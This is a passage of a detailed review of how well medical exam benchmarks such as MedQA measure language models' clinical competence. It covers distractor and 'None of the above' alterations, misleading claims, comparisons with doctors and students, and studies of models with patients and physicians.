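The models differ from row to row, so comparing similar models is fairer. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B are close in size, and both scored 60% on the original questions. New distractors lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score by 14 or 15 points. Adding an irrelevant sentence lowered Llama 3 8B's score by 10 points in MedDistractQA and 24 in MEDQA-TD. DeepSeek-R1 lost 8.8 points when "None of the other answers" replaced the keyed answer. It lost only 2.1 points when ten everyday sentences were added, a drop small enough to be noise.

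Altering only the case can therefore lower accuracy too. How strongly a change points to a particular wrong answer seems to matter more than whether the change is in the case or the options. Ordinary irrelevant details lower accuracy less than new distractors or a missing correct answer do, at least for strong models.

### Frontier models of 2026

The best evidence on newer commercial models comes from a different test, which adds false statements rather than irrelevant ones. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) added one invented medical claim supporting a wrong option. Accuracy on 3,112 MedQA items fell from 93.2% to 70.2% for GPT-5.4, from 84.8% to 54.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 90.1% to 33.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

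These falls are partly due to the test itself. Clinicians reviewed 89 items from the wider benchmark and found that the keyed answer was still clearly the best one in only 84% of them. If the models had rightly changed their answers on all the other items, that would explain up to 15 points of GPT-5.4's 23-point fall, but only a quarter of Gemini's 56-point fall. Exam candidates also normally assume that what a question tells them is true.

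One type of claim in *MedMisBench* is closer to MedDistractQA, because it exaggerates an incidental detail or adds an irrelevant one. Across all the question sources, such claims overturned 8% of GPT-5.4's correct answers, 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 21% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Frontier models are less easily swayed by irrelevant detail than by invented rules. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports that, in a test of only 40 cases, contradictions in the case overturned 5.9% of DeepSeek's correct answers, 10.3% of Gemini 3 Pro's and 15.0% of Qwen3-Max's. These rates probably represent two, four and six answers.

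The effect of a false claim depends heavily on its supposed source. Zhou and colleagues found that false claims overturned 55% of GPT-5.4's correct answers when stated as plain fact, 47% when attributed to an authority such as a guideline, and 6% when attributed to the patient. For three other models, a warning that the added context might be false lowered the share of overturned answers by 10 to 14 percentage points.

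Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, compared these invented claims with a bare assertion that a wrong option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the promoted option on 21% of items after an invented claim and on 49% after the assertion, which contained no medical information. This looks more like following the prompt than misreading the case. This tendency could still harm patients, because a mistaken diagnosis copied between clinical notes would reach the model as an established fact.

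## Does a fall in accuracy prove that competence was overstated?

A fall in accuracy proves that the original score overstated competence only if three assumptions hold:

- The altered item takes the same medical knowledge as the original.
- The keyed answer is still the only best answer.
- A competent person would score as well on the altered items as on the originals.

If all of these assumptions hold, a model that loses accuracy must have answered some of the original questions correctly without the relevant knowledge. Bedi and colleagues reason this way about their substituted items. But each assumption is doubtful for at least some altered items, so a fall in accuracy is evidence that competence was overstated, but not proof.

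### Is the keyed answer still the best one?

A fall in accuracy often doesn't prove that competence was overstated, because the altered items can be faulty. Bedi's clinician did not accept 32 of the 100 substituted items, and some model-written distractors are probably defensible answers too. If 10% of the altered items gained a second answer as good as the keyed one, and a model with 85% accuracy chose the two equally often, those items alone would lower its score by about 4 points.

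A single reviewer will also miss some faulty items. If three of the 68 items left in Bedi's study still had a defensible medical option, they could explain half of DeepSeek-R1's net loss of six correct answers, but very little of Llama 3.3 70B's loss of 26.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, made the same substitution in the general test MMLU and give an example of how it fails. The question asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind, and the keyed answer is "a fetus". With that option gone, "an embryo" is the stage just before and looks close enough to be right. The team had GPT-4o exclude questions like this one, but on a sample of 200 its judgements matched a human's only 72.4% of the time. (They also report a kappa of 0.82 for the same sample. One of the figures must be wrong, because kappa can't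 be higher than the share of agreement.)

Many medical questions call for judgement. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* warns exam writers against using "None of the above" in such questions, because the candidate then has to compare each option with every possible answer that isn't listed.

### Does the altered item take the same knowledge?

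The MedQA item about the man with pain on urinating would take more knowledge if gonorrhoea were one of the options, because the candidate would have to know how doctors tell two similar infections apart. A model that passes the easy version and fails the hard one has some real knowledge, though less than its score on the easy version might suggest. (Gonorrhoea might even be a defensible answer here, since ordinary urine cultures often miss the bacterium that causes it.)

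Removing the answer options does not seem to change the knowledge needed to answer a question. Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that withholding the options did not change the medical content of their questions. They conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score measures the ability to use the options, by eliminating implausible ones or recognising the right one.

However, recognising the right answer also takes knowledge. Psychologists distinguish recognition from recall, which is generally harder for people. Klapproth (2025), in *Welche Rolle spielen Distraktoren in Multiple-Choice-Aufgaben für die Testqualität?*, applies the distinction to "None of the above". When this option replaces the right answer, a candidate who could have recognised that answer now has to recall it. A fall in accuracy on such items therefore shows that the original score overstated recall, but not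 necessarily that it overstated medical knowledge.

### How much of a fall can guessing explain?

Even with a perfect answer key, better distractors should lower accuracy, because they make lucky guesses rarer. The usual formula for guessing can show by how much, if *m* counts only the options that a model finds equally tempting (including the keyed answer) and leaves out those it can easily reject:

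*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*.

If accuracy is 85% and the model guesses between two options when it doesn't know the answer (*m* = 2), then *k*, the share of answers it knows, is 70%. If all four options are made equally tempting, expected accuracy is 70% plus a quarter of the remaining 30%, or 77.5%. Accuracy falls by 7.5 percentage points although the model knows as much as before.

DeepSeek V3 went from 85% to 70% on MedQA when Yang and colleagues gave it their graph-guided distractors. That is 7.5 points below the 77.5% that the formula predicts. There are several possible reasons:

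- The new distractors may be more tempting than the keyed answer. If the model always fell for one of them when it didn't know the answer, it would score exactly 70%.
- Some items may be faulty. If 19% of them had a second answer as good as the keyed one, that would explain the whole gap.
- The original distractors may have been weaker than the formula assumed, so that the model knew less than 70% of the answers to begin with.

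The table shows how much depends on the original distractors. Each row starts from an accuracy of 85%.

| Tempting options in the original item (*m*) | Share of answers known (*k*) | Expected accuracy with four tempting options |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0% | 85.0% |
| 3 | 77.5% | 83.1% |
| 2 | 70.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.6 | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| 1.5 | 55.0% | 66.3% |

If the value is 1.6, a model that doesn't know the answer still picks it 62.5% of the time. DeepSeek V3 would then have known 60% of the answers, and better distractors alone would explain its fall in accuracy.

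Nobody seems to have measured *m* for a model on MedQA, but there is some evidence from doctors. *A comparison of 3- and 4-option multiple-choice items* reports on two exams for doctors training in a subspecialty. Between 36% and 63% of the distractors in four-option items did not work properly, depending on the exam and the criterion, for example because hardly anyone chose them. That leaves one or two useful distractors per item, which puts *m* between 2.1 and 2.9 for these doctors. Cutting the items to three options made one exam about 2 points easier and had no significant effect on the other.

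GPT-5-mini scored 44% on MedQA with the question hidden, which corresponds to an *m* of about 2.3. Reading the case should help a model reject more options, so the true *m* is probably lower.

The formula also simplifies by assuming that a model either knows an answer or doesn't, and that a model that knows the answer will choose it whatever the distractors are. The tests with irrelevant sentences showed that models often prefer the keyed answer by only a narrow margin, so a good distractor could reverse that preference.

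Data from students show a similar limit. Jonsdottir, Jonmundsson and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of the Number of Distractors*, fitted a formula of this kind to answers from 271 students on a statistics course in Iceland and estimated that 17% of the students were guessing. If so, accuracy should fall from 91% with one distractor to 87% with three and 85% with seven. Measured accuracy stayed at 91% with two distractors, then fell to 89% with three and 83% with seven. The software drew the distractors at random from a pool, so a longer list was more likely to include a very tempting one, which may be why accuracy kept falling.

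### How do people do on altered items?

Harder questions lower almost anyone's score, so a drop in a model's score means little without a human drop to compare it with. Education researchers have studied "None of the above" in human exams for decades and mostly find that it makes questions harder when it is the correct answer. Tam and colleagues cite a study by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42%.

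Klapproth randomly assigned 128 students to three versions of a 30-item test of political knowledge. One version had ordinary options, and the other two offered "None of the above" on every item. It was the correct answer on 20 items in one of these versions and on 10 in the other. Little (2023), in *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students' Confidence?*, mostly tested the option as a wrong answer. The table compares these results with those from the Icelandic course.

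| Test | Ordinary options | "None of the above" is correct | "None of the above" is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiBattista's students | 61% | 42% | – |
| Political knowledge, Germany | 75% | 49% (correct on two-thirds of items) | 44% (wrong on two-thirds of items) |
| Statistics course, Iceland | 89% | 86% | 82% |
| Trivia questions, California | 56% | – | 53% |

Students' scores therefore fell by 3 to 26 points when the option was correct on all or most of the items. Models start from higher scores, so dividing the altered score by the original gives a fairer comparison. The students kept 65% to 97% of their original score, and Bedi's six models kept 53% to 90%. The ranges overlap a good deal, though these students were not doctors and only the models answered medical questions.

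The size of the fall seems to depend on what people are used to. The Icelandic students had practised many such questions in online drills that showed them the right answer afterwards, and they lost only 3 points. The German students saw the option on every item of an unsupervised online test. In the version where it was usually wrong, it made up more than half of their wrong answers. Little's students saw it on about half of the items, and it was correct on a fifth of those. They did about as well with it as without it.

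Little also describes an experiment in which people answered trivia questions either with no options or with a list on which "None of the above" was correct. They got more right with no options. Some of them must have avoided "None of the above" even though they could have recalled the answer, so a person can have the knowledge and still get the altered item wrong.

Such habits don't fully explain why these items are hard. *Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative*, a mathematical analysis of idealised tests, also finds the altered items harder, although guessing offsets some of the difficulty when "None of the above" is correct.

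### How do doctors do?

Doctors would be the right comparison for medical questions, but the Bedi, Yang and Lasik studies tested only models on their altered questions. FreeMedQA includes a human comparison for a different change, removing the answer options. People's scores fell by more than half as much as the models' did.

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, tested ten physicians and five models on reworded patient cases. The rewording changed or removed the patient's gender, or made the account more emotional or more uncertain. For each case, the physicians and models decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed a visit, and whether they needed a test or referral. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians who had read the original version. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

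On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority 91.7% of the time, and individual physicians 90.5% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 points when the patient's account was reworded to be more emotional and colloquial. To check that the rewording had not changed the medical content, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on the cases where the physicians' majority recommendation was the same for both versions. On those cases, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on average, while accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 1.3 for MedGemma 27B and 14.2 for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

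This is good evidence that some models change their answers when doctors don't. But we can't use the 0.8-point figure to estimate how much doctors are affected, because the team chose cases where the doctors' answers were stable, and didn't do the same for the models. The study also altered only the cases, so it doesn't show how doctors would cope with tempting distractors or a missing answer.

In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, five physicians also took a test that language models had written from scratch. The physicians answered 85.6% of the 90 questions correctly, compared with 94.4% for the models. The models were counted as right on a question if at least half of them chose the correct answer. The gap could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). The physicians' score is close to the 87% usually given for experts on MedQA, so these questions were probably not unusually hard for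 doctors.

How the researchers combined the physicians' answers had a large effect on accuracy, which was 73% on the 30 questions that one physician answered and 92% on the 60 that two physicians answered, with a further step to resolve disagreements. Anyone comparing doctors with models should therefore state whether the human figure is for a doctor working alone.

### The case for pattern matching

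Bedi and colleagues base their argument on more than how far accuracy fell. A model that had worked out from the case that the newborn with the inward-turning foot needed only reassurance should have found that answer missing from the options. Bedi told Dolan that the consistency of the decline surprised the team most, since even the reasoning models got worse. She compared the models to a student who does very well on practice tests but fails when the questions are worded differently.

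Tam and colleagues' results add some support. They tested 28 models with step-by-step prompts, and accuracy typically fell by 30% to 50% when "None of the above" replaced the right answer. When it replaced a wrong answer, the models scored about as well as on the original questions, so the phrase itself evidently doesn't confuse them.

The fall was also much smaller in college mathematics (18%) than in business ethics (66%). Tam and colleagues suggest that a mathematics problem has a definite answer, which a model can calculate and then look for among the options, whereas in a subject like ethics it has to weigh the options against one another. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that models choose whichever option seems least wrong. A model that did this in medicine could score well without working out a diagnosis. However, business ethics also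 has more questions whose second-best answer could be defended as correct, so faulty questions could also explain the difference.

### The case against

A model can know the answer and still pick the least wrong option. In ReMedQA, GPT-5-mini answered 85.8% of the questions correctly without options, but chose "None of the provided options" on only 64.1% when that was the correct choice. So on at least 21.7% of the questions, it gave the right answer when asked openly but picked a wrong one from a list, though the true share may be lower because the open answers were graded generously. Little describes the same pattern in people.

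Training can change this behaviour without adding knowledge. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on its own right and wrong answers to questions that included "None of the above". When that option was correct, the model scored 57.7%, compared with 28.5% for a version trained only on ordinary questions. The two versions scored almost the same on ordinary questions (63.2% and 63.6%). The gain carried over to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where accuracy rose from 18.2% to 38.9%.

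Part of the gain came from the trained model choosing "None of the above" more often in general. On MMLU questions where that option was wrong, its accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7%. But the gain was three times as large as this loss, so the model must also have become better at telling when the option was right. A simple warning has a similar effect in some models, as Kim and Jung found with Gemini 3 Flash on mathematics questions.

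Another objection is that the tested models are old. Bedi and colleagues ran their tests in March and April 2025, and The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* notes that they left out newer reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. It adds that nobody knows whether models lack the ability to reason or apply it unreliably. Most of the newer models that Du and colleagues tested in October 2026 still lost accuracy on the same substitution, although they had to answer without reasoning first.

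If better models lose less accuracy, the falls may reflect a weakness that will pass as models improve, but the evidence is mixed. The two reasoning models in Bedi's study lost the least, while the six models in Yang's all lost 14 or 15 points on MedQA, whatever their original score. Lasik and colleagues combined three kinds of alteration on the Polish exams. Qwen3.5 9B kept 34% of its original accuracy, the 35-billion-parameter version 54% and the 122-billion one 61%. But Llama 3 8B kept 46% and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B only 34%, so greater size alone does not ensure a smaller loss.

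A low score when "None of the other answers" replaces the right answer is better evidence that a model accepts lists of wrong answers than that it lacks medical knowledge. That is still a serious fault, since a doctor may ask a model to choose from a shortlist that leaves out the right diagnosis. When more tempting distractors lower a score, the right answer is still listed, so this fault can't explain the fall. Such a fall is better evidence that the original score overstated how well the model can distinguish similar conditions, provided that the new distractors are really wrong.

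### A study that could decide

A better study would use new exam questions, to limit the effect of memory, and write several versions of each one: the original, one with more tempting distractors, one with "None of the above" as the correct answer, one with it as a wrong answer, and one with no options. Pachai's *Evaluating the use of 'none of the above' in multiple choice testing* describes a practical way to give people such versions. In a psychology course with about 3,000 students a year, he made five forms of each exam and rotated the versions of five questions among them. Each student saw every question once and every version once. The questions were harder with "None of the above" as the correct answer, but they separated strong students from weak ones about as well as before.

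In a medical study, several clinicians would first answer the altered items without seeing the key, and the researchers would drop any item where a clinician disagreed with the key. A separate group of doctors would then take the test under supervision. Using different doctors for the two jobs would avoid the problem in Gourabathina's analysis, where the physicians' own answers decided which cases to keep. The researchers should test current models with reasoning switched on and give them the same instructions as the doctors, including a warning that "None of the above" is sometimes correct.

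A test could require anyone who chose "None of the above" to write down the right answer too, as Pachai suggests for future studies. It could later give anyone who wrongly rejected that option the same question without any options. If a model then answered correctly, its mistake came from how it handled the list.

The main result would be how much more accuracy the models lose than the doctors do:

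*D* = (*M*₀ − *M*₁) − (*H*₀ − *H*₁),

where *M* and *H* are the accuracy of a model and of the doctors, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the original and altered items. For FreeMedQA, where the models lost 39 points and people lost 22, *D* is 17 points. If *D* were near zero, the altered items would simply be harder for everyone. If it were large and the model also failed the open-ended version more often than the doctors did, the original score probably did overstate its knowledge.

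Such a study would be feasible. Suppose it compares two versions of 500 items, with three doctors answering each version of each item. If the doctors are right about 80% of the time and a fifth of the model's answers switch between right and wrong from one version to the other, the margin of error on *D* is roughly 5 points. The study would need 3,000 answers from doctors, or 50 each from 60 doctors.

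## Do exam scores predict how a system does with patients and clinicians?

Exam scores only roughly predict how a system does with patients and clinicians. Models with much higher scores tend to give better and safer advice on realistic cases, but small score differences between the leading models barely predict which is safer. The exams also test the model alone, so they don't measure what happens when a person has to describe the problem and act on the reply.

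### Members of the public with a chatbot

The clearest evidence on that last point comes from a randomised study at Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults short descriptions of everyday medical problems and asked them to imagine having them at home. Participants had to choose a level of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and name the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

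Three groups of participants used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each person completed up to two scenarios, which gave 600 answers per group. The table shows how the models did.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
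| Names a relevant condition, working alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Names a relevant condition, talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chooses the right level of care, working alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants with a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot group, which implies a rate somewhat under 50%.

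The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time on average when they read the whole scenario, and 69% of the time when a participant described it to them. The conversation therefore lowered the rate by about 26 points. The rate was at least another 34 points lower in the participants' final answers.

Participants often left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the person added more later in only seven of those. The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

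Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were correct, which is hardly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

The scoring explains part of the gap between models and people. An answer counted as correct if any one of its conditions was on the doctors' list, which favours answers that list more conditions, and participants named only 1.33 on average. They were also paid volunteers who were not ill, and a worried patient might type more. But the control group was scored and paid in the same way, so neither the scoring nor the use of paid volunteers easily explains why people did worse with a chatbot than without one.

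### What the exam questions predicted

Bean and colleagues also tested the three models on 236 MedQA questions that mentioned the conditions in the scenarios. For each model and scenario, they compared the model's accuracy on the related questions with the success rate of participants who used that model. The model's accuracy was higher in 56 of 60 comparisons, and in several it was above 80% while the participants' success rate was below 20%. Overall, exam accuracy and participants' success were largely uncorrelated.

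Small samples could produce much of that result. There were 40 questions each for pneumonia and anaemia but only six for tinnitus, and with six questions the margin of error on a score of 80% is about 32 points. The study also mainly compares scenarios rather than models. A model's score on gallstone questions may be a poor guide to how well people with gallstone symptoms will use it, but a model with a higher overall score might still help people more. Three models are too few to test that well. Command R+ named relevant conditions least often when working alone, and its users named the fewest, which is consistent with a weak link between how well a model does alone and how well its users do.

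Having another language model play the patient is cheaper than testing with people. The Oxford team tried this with GPT-4o in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of them and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, both well above the rates for real participants. However, simulated patients and people named the right conditions in different scenarios, and their success at choosing the level of care was only weakly related across scenarios.

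All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher exam scores will lead to better results with real users. They recommend that developers, policymakers and regulators consider testing these systems with people before public release.

### Textbook cases in laboratory medicine

Models lose some accuracy when they have to write out a diagnosis and a plan, even before any user is involved. Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026), in *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, tested three models on 100 cases from a clinical pathology textbook. For each case, every model first answered the book's open-ended questions and then five new multiple-choice questions. Two specialists graded the open-ended answers without knowing which model wrote them.

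| | ChatGPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 96% | 95% | 94% |
| Diagnosis fully in agreement with the reference | 88% | 84% | 82% |
| Management score (1 to 6) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Answers with clearly unsafe advice | 2% | 4% | 5% |

The models rank in the same order on every row, although three models would rank in the same order on any two rows one time in six by chance. The exam-style scores also overstated how well the models diagnosed, since each model failed to give a fully correct diagnosis about three times as often as it got a multiple-choice question wrong. All three models scored lowest on management out of the four graded areas.

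Each model answered the multiple-choice questions in the same conversation as its written answer and could refer back to that answer, so the questions were not a separate exam. They also covered more than diagnosis, so the format alone doesn't explain the threefold difference. There were too few unsafe answers to rank the models. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the 95% interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. The graders flagged only clear-cut dangers.

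The study's overall scores warrant some caution. Each should be the sum of the scores for the four graded areas, but Gemini's is 0.3 points above that sum and DeepSeek's is 0.5 points above it, more than rounding can produce. The textbook may also have been in the models' training data. Its cases, like exam questions, present the relevant facts in an orderly way, whereas real patient records have gaps and contradictions.

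### Harm in advice on real cases

For *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) took 100 cases from written consultations at Stanford in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. They changed details to protect the patients but kept much of the uncertainty. A model writes a plan instead of picking an option, and the plan may include tests, drugs, referrals and advice to the patient.

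To score the plans, the team listed 4,249 actions that a doctor might take across the cases. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9 according to whether its benefits outweighed its harms. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less is an error of commission. An error is severe if the action's rating is at either end of the scale. A language model matched each plan to the list, and it agreed with physicians (a kappa of 0.80) about as closely as they agreed with one another (0.78).

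In the main set of 28 models, up to 22.6% of cases contained an error with the potential for severe harm, and the best models made about a third as many of these errors as the worst. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Ordinary exam questions rarely test for omissions because they list the right action, so the candidate only has to recognise it. A baseline plan that only reassured the patient scored as more harmful than the plans of every model.

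These percentages don't measure how often patients would be injured. A doctor had found each case puzzling enough to refer, and in practice, a doctor would usually read the advice before acting on it. The grader may also count an action as missing when a plan only implies it.

The overall score combines precision *P*, the share of a plan's actions that the experts considered appropriate, with recall *R*, the share of appropriate actions that the plan included:

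*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Severe errors count 24 times as much as mild ones in both shares, and a plan with any severe error scores zero.

Wu and colleagues compared their results with scores on six other benchmarks, some medical and some general. Across all models, a single benchmark accounted for a median of 62% of the variation in *F*₁ and 53% of the variation in the rate of severe errors (*R*²). Among the top half of models on each benchmark, the medians fell to 20% and 9%. The other benchmarks were therefore useful for telling weak models from strong ones, but of little use for choosing among the strong ones.

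A fall of this kind is partly arithmetic. When only the top half remains, scores vary less, and a correlation shrinks even if the underlying relationship is the same. If a share *v* of the original variance in benchmark scores remains, the expected value is

*R*′² = *vR*² / (*vR*² + 1 − *R*²).

For scores that follow a bell curve, *v* is about 0.36 in the top half. That alone would lower 62% to 37%, and 53% to 29%. On a saturated test, *v* would be even smaller, and a value of 0.15 would lower 62% to the 20% the team found. The weak correlation among top-scoring models therefore doesn't prove that medical knowledge stops mattering for safety. Either way, a one-point lead on MedQA gives a buyer almost no information about which model will leave out an urgent test.

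### Doctors and models on the same cases

Other evidence is more favourable to the models. In a randomised trial, Wu and colleagues had 101 generalist physicians write plans for NOHARM cases. Each physician handled six cases, two with ordinary references and no AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Their plans scored significantly higher with access to AI.

The gain was small compared with what the model could do alone. Leading models working without a physician scored well above the physicians. Physicians who used GPT-5.4 typically sent it one message, and they often left essential advice from its reply out of their plans. As in the Oxford study, much of the model's knowledge did not reach the final decision, but here the physicians still improved. They may have been better than the Oxford participants at describing a case and judging the reply, and GPT-5.4 is also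 much newer than the models in that study.

The scoring may exaggerate the models' lead over physicians. Busy doctors tend to write short plans, and an unstated step counts as an omission even if any colleague would assume it. Eight language models also generated the possible actions that specialists rated, so the list may resemble what a model would write.

Models also outscored physicians in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compared them on about 150 primary care cases. Doctorina, listed in the table, is a system built for clinical use. The scores are on a scale from 0 to 100 and are not percentages of correct answers.

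| | Choice of tests | Initial treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.3 | 86.6 |
| Doctorina | 89.4 | 83.7 |
| Kimi | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| GPT | 80.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini | 72.1 | 62.9 |
| Physicians | 66.9 | 61.2 |

Graders rated 20.7% of the physicians' answers poor or very poor, compared with 14.0% of Gemini's and 4.7% of Opus's. Opus led Gemini by 18 points on diagnostic tests and 24 on treatment. A clinic could not have predicted differences that large from exam scores, because recent models from these developers are mostly within a few points of one another on MedQA.

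In both studies the doctors worked from written cases, and nobody tracked whether patients got better. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians’ interactions with AI*, a commentary, describes the same imbalance in the wider literature, where models often do better than expert clinicians on structured reasoning tasks but have few real-world applications.

### Conversations and checklists

HealthBench, which OpenAI introduced in May 2025, tests how well language models reply to patients and clinicians in 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote a checklist for each conversation, with 48,562 criteria in all, and a language model checks the replies against these criteria. OpenAI said at the launch that models already outperformed experts at writing such replies, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

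The best model at the time scored 60% overall and 32% on HealthBench Hard, where Muse Spark later scored 42.8%. A model with a good average can also give some bad replies. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower than the average, and that models were unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. In the Oxford study, the weakness in asking for missing information would have mattered most, because many people began with an incomplete description.

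*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work, with 121 real clinical tasks in five categories. A panel of language models graded the answers, and its ratings agreed with clinicians' ratings at 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Clinicians agreed with each other slightly less, at 0.43. Neither figure is high, so one model's small lead over another may depend on who did the grading.

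Scores can be far lower on cases chosen to be hard. For *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) had clinicians write five such cases, including a ruptured aorta at a hospital with no vascular surgeon. The clinicians also wrote 184 criteria for a good answer and weighted each from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). A model's score is the weight of the criteria it met as a percentage of the total weight. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 47%, GPT-5.4 38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%.

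GPT-5.4 scored 93% on MedQA questions in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. Its average on these five cases was much lower, partly because Ismail and colleagues kept a case only if the three models averaged below 60% on it. One case, about a woman pregnant with twins who had asthma and pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy), also pulled the averages down, because no model scored above 12% on it. Without that case, the averages would be 56% for Claude, 46% for GPT-5.4 and about 45% for Gemini.

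The pre-eclampsia case also shows that open-ended tests can have disputable answer keys. Its central criterion was that asthma is a *relative* contraindication to labetalol, a blood pressure drug, meaning that doctors should weigh the benefit against the risk. All three models failed because they called the drug contraindicated without that qualification. Their answer was cautious and had some official support, since US labelling for labetalol lists bronchial asthma as a contraindication.

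Ismail and colleagues report as their main finding that models met 80% to 90% of the trivial criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. However, there were only ten trivial criteria, and the models met 27% to 45% of those with a middle weight of 3, about the same as for the critical ones. The results therefore don't show that models do worse as clinical importance rises. A well-formatted answer can still miss most of the medical content, since the models met every criterion for style but fewer than half of those for reasoning and safety.

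### General models and clinicians' search tools

Doctors can also use products built for them, such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which answer clinical questions from the medical literature. A team at NYU Langone Health compared these two with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. The team used 500 MedQA questions, HealthBench conversations, and 100 questions from practicing physicians.

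The three general models did better in all three parts, as heise online's *Medicine* reports. On the physicians' questions, 12 doctors rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that they rated correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. An earlier version of the work by Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, reached the same conclusion with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In this comparison, the models that did better on the exam questions also got better ratings from the doctors.

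In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski describes OpenEvidence's objection that the benchmarks were contaminated because general models had seen the questions. JMIR reports that the journal's peer reviewers had raised the same concern and that a panel of three AI models had graded the benchmark answers. A letter to the journal's editors called for a retraction and a public apology. The objection applies to MedQA and HealthBench but much less to the 100 physicians' questions, which human doctors graded. It is also somewhat inconsistent with the company's own publicity for Darwin's perfect score on MedQA.

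A later study may suggest the opposite. iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, a company blog post, describes a preprint in which specialists graded answers to real OpenEvidence queries and ranked OpenEvidence first on every measure. The test may favour OpenEvidence because the questions came from its own users, just as public benchmarks may favour models that were trained on them. A hospital could find out which system works best for its staff by collecting a few hundred of their questions and having doctors grade each system's answers without knowing which system produced them.

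### What to ask a vendor who quotes an exam score

A vendor's exam score is more useful with answers to these questions:

- **Which model version and settings produced the score, and are they the ones on sale?** Switching reasoning on or off can change a score by many points. Ulutaş and Pekmezci used the public websites of three chatbots and could not see which build had answered, so a customer may not be able to tell when the model changes.
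- **Which questions did the model answer, and how many?** For MedQA, the vendor should say whether they were the official test set, and whether anyone removed or corrected faulty questions first.
- **What options did the model see?** The vendor should say how many there were, and should also have results for the same questions without options, and for lists where the right answer is missing but the model can reject them all.
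- **How did the vendor check for contamination?** A good answer would be a score on an exam that examiners wrote after the model's training ended, or on unpublished questions of similar difficulty.
- **How do the intended users do with the system, compared with what they use now?** For a public chatbot, that means a trial with members of the public who describe symptoms in their own words and language. For a tool that advises doctors, it means comparing doctors' decisions with and without it, and counting the necessary steps they leave out as well as the wrong ones they take.

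<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: this section leaves out what regulators ask for and the Utah prescribing pilot, because none of the pages supplied for it covers either. -->
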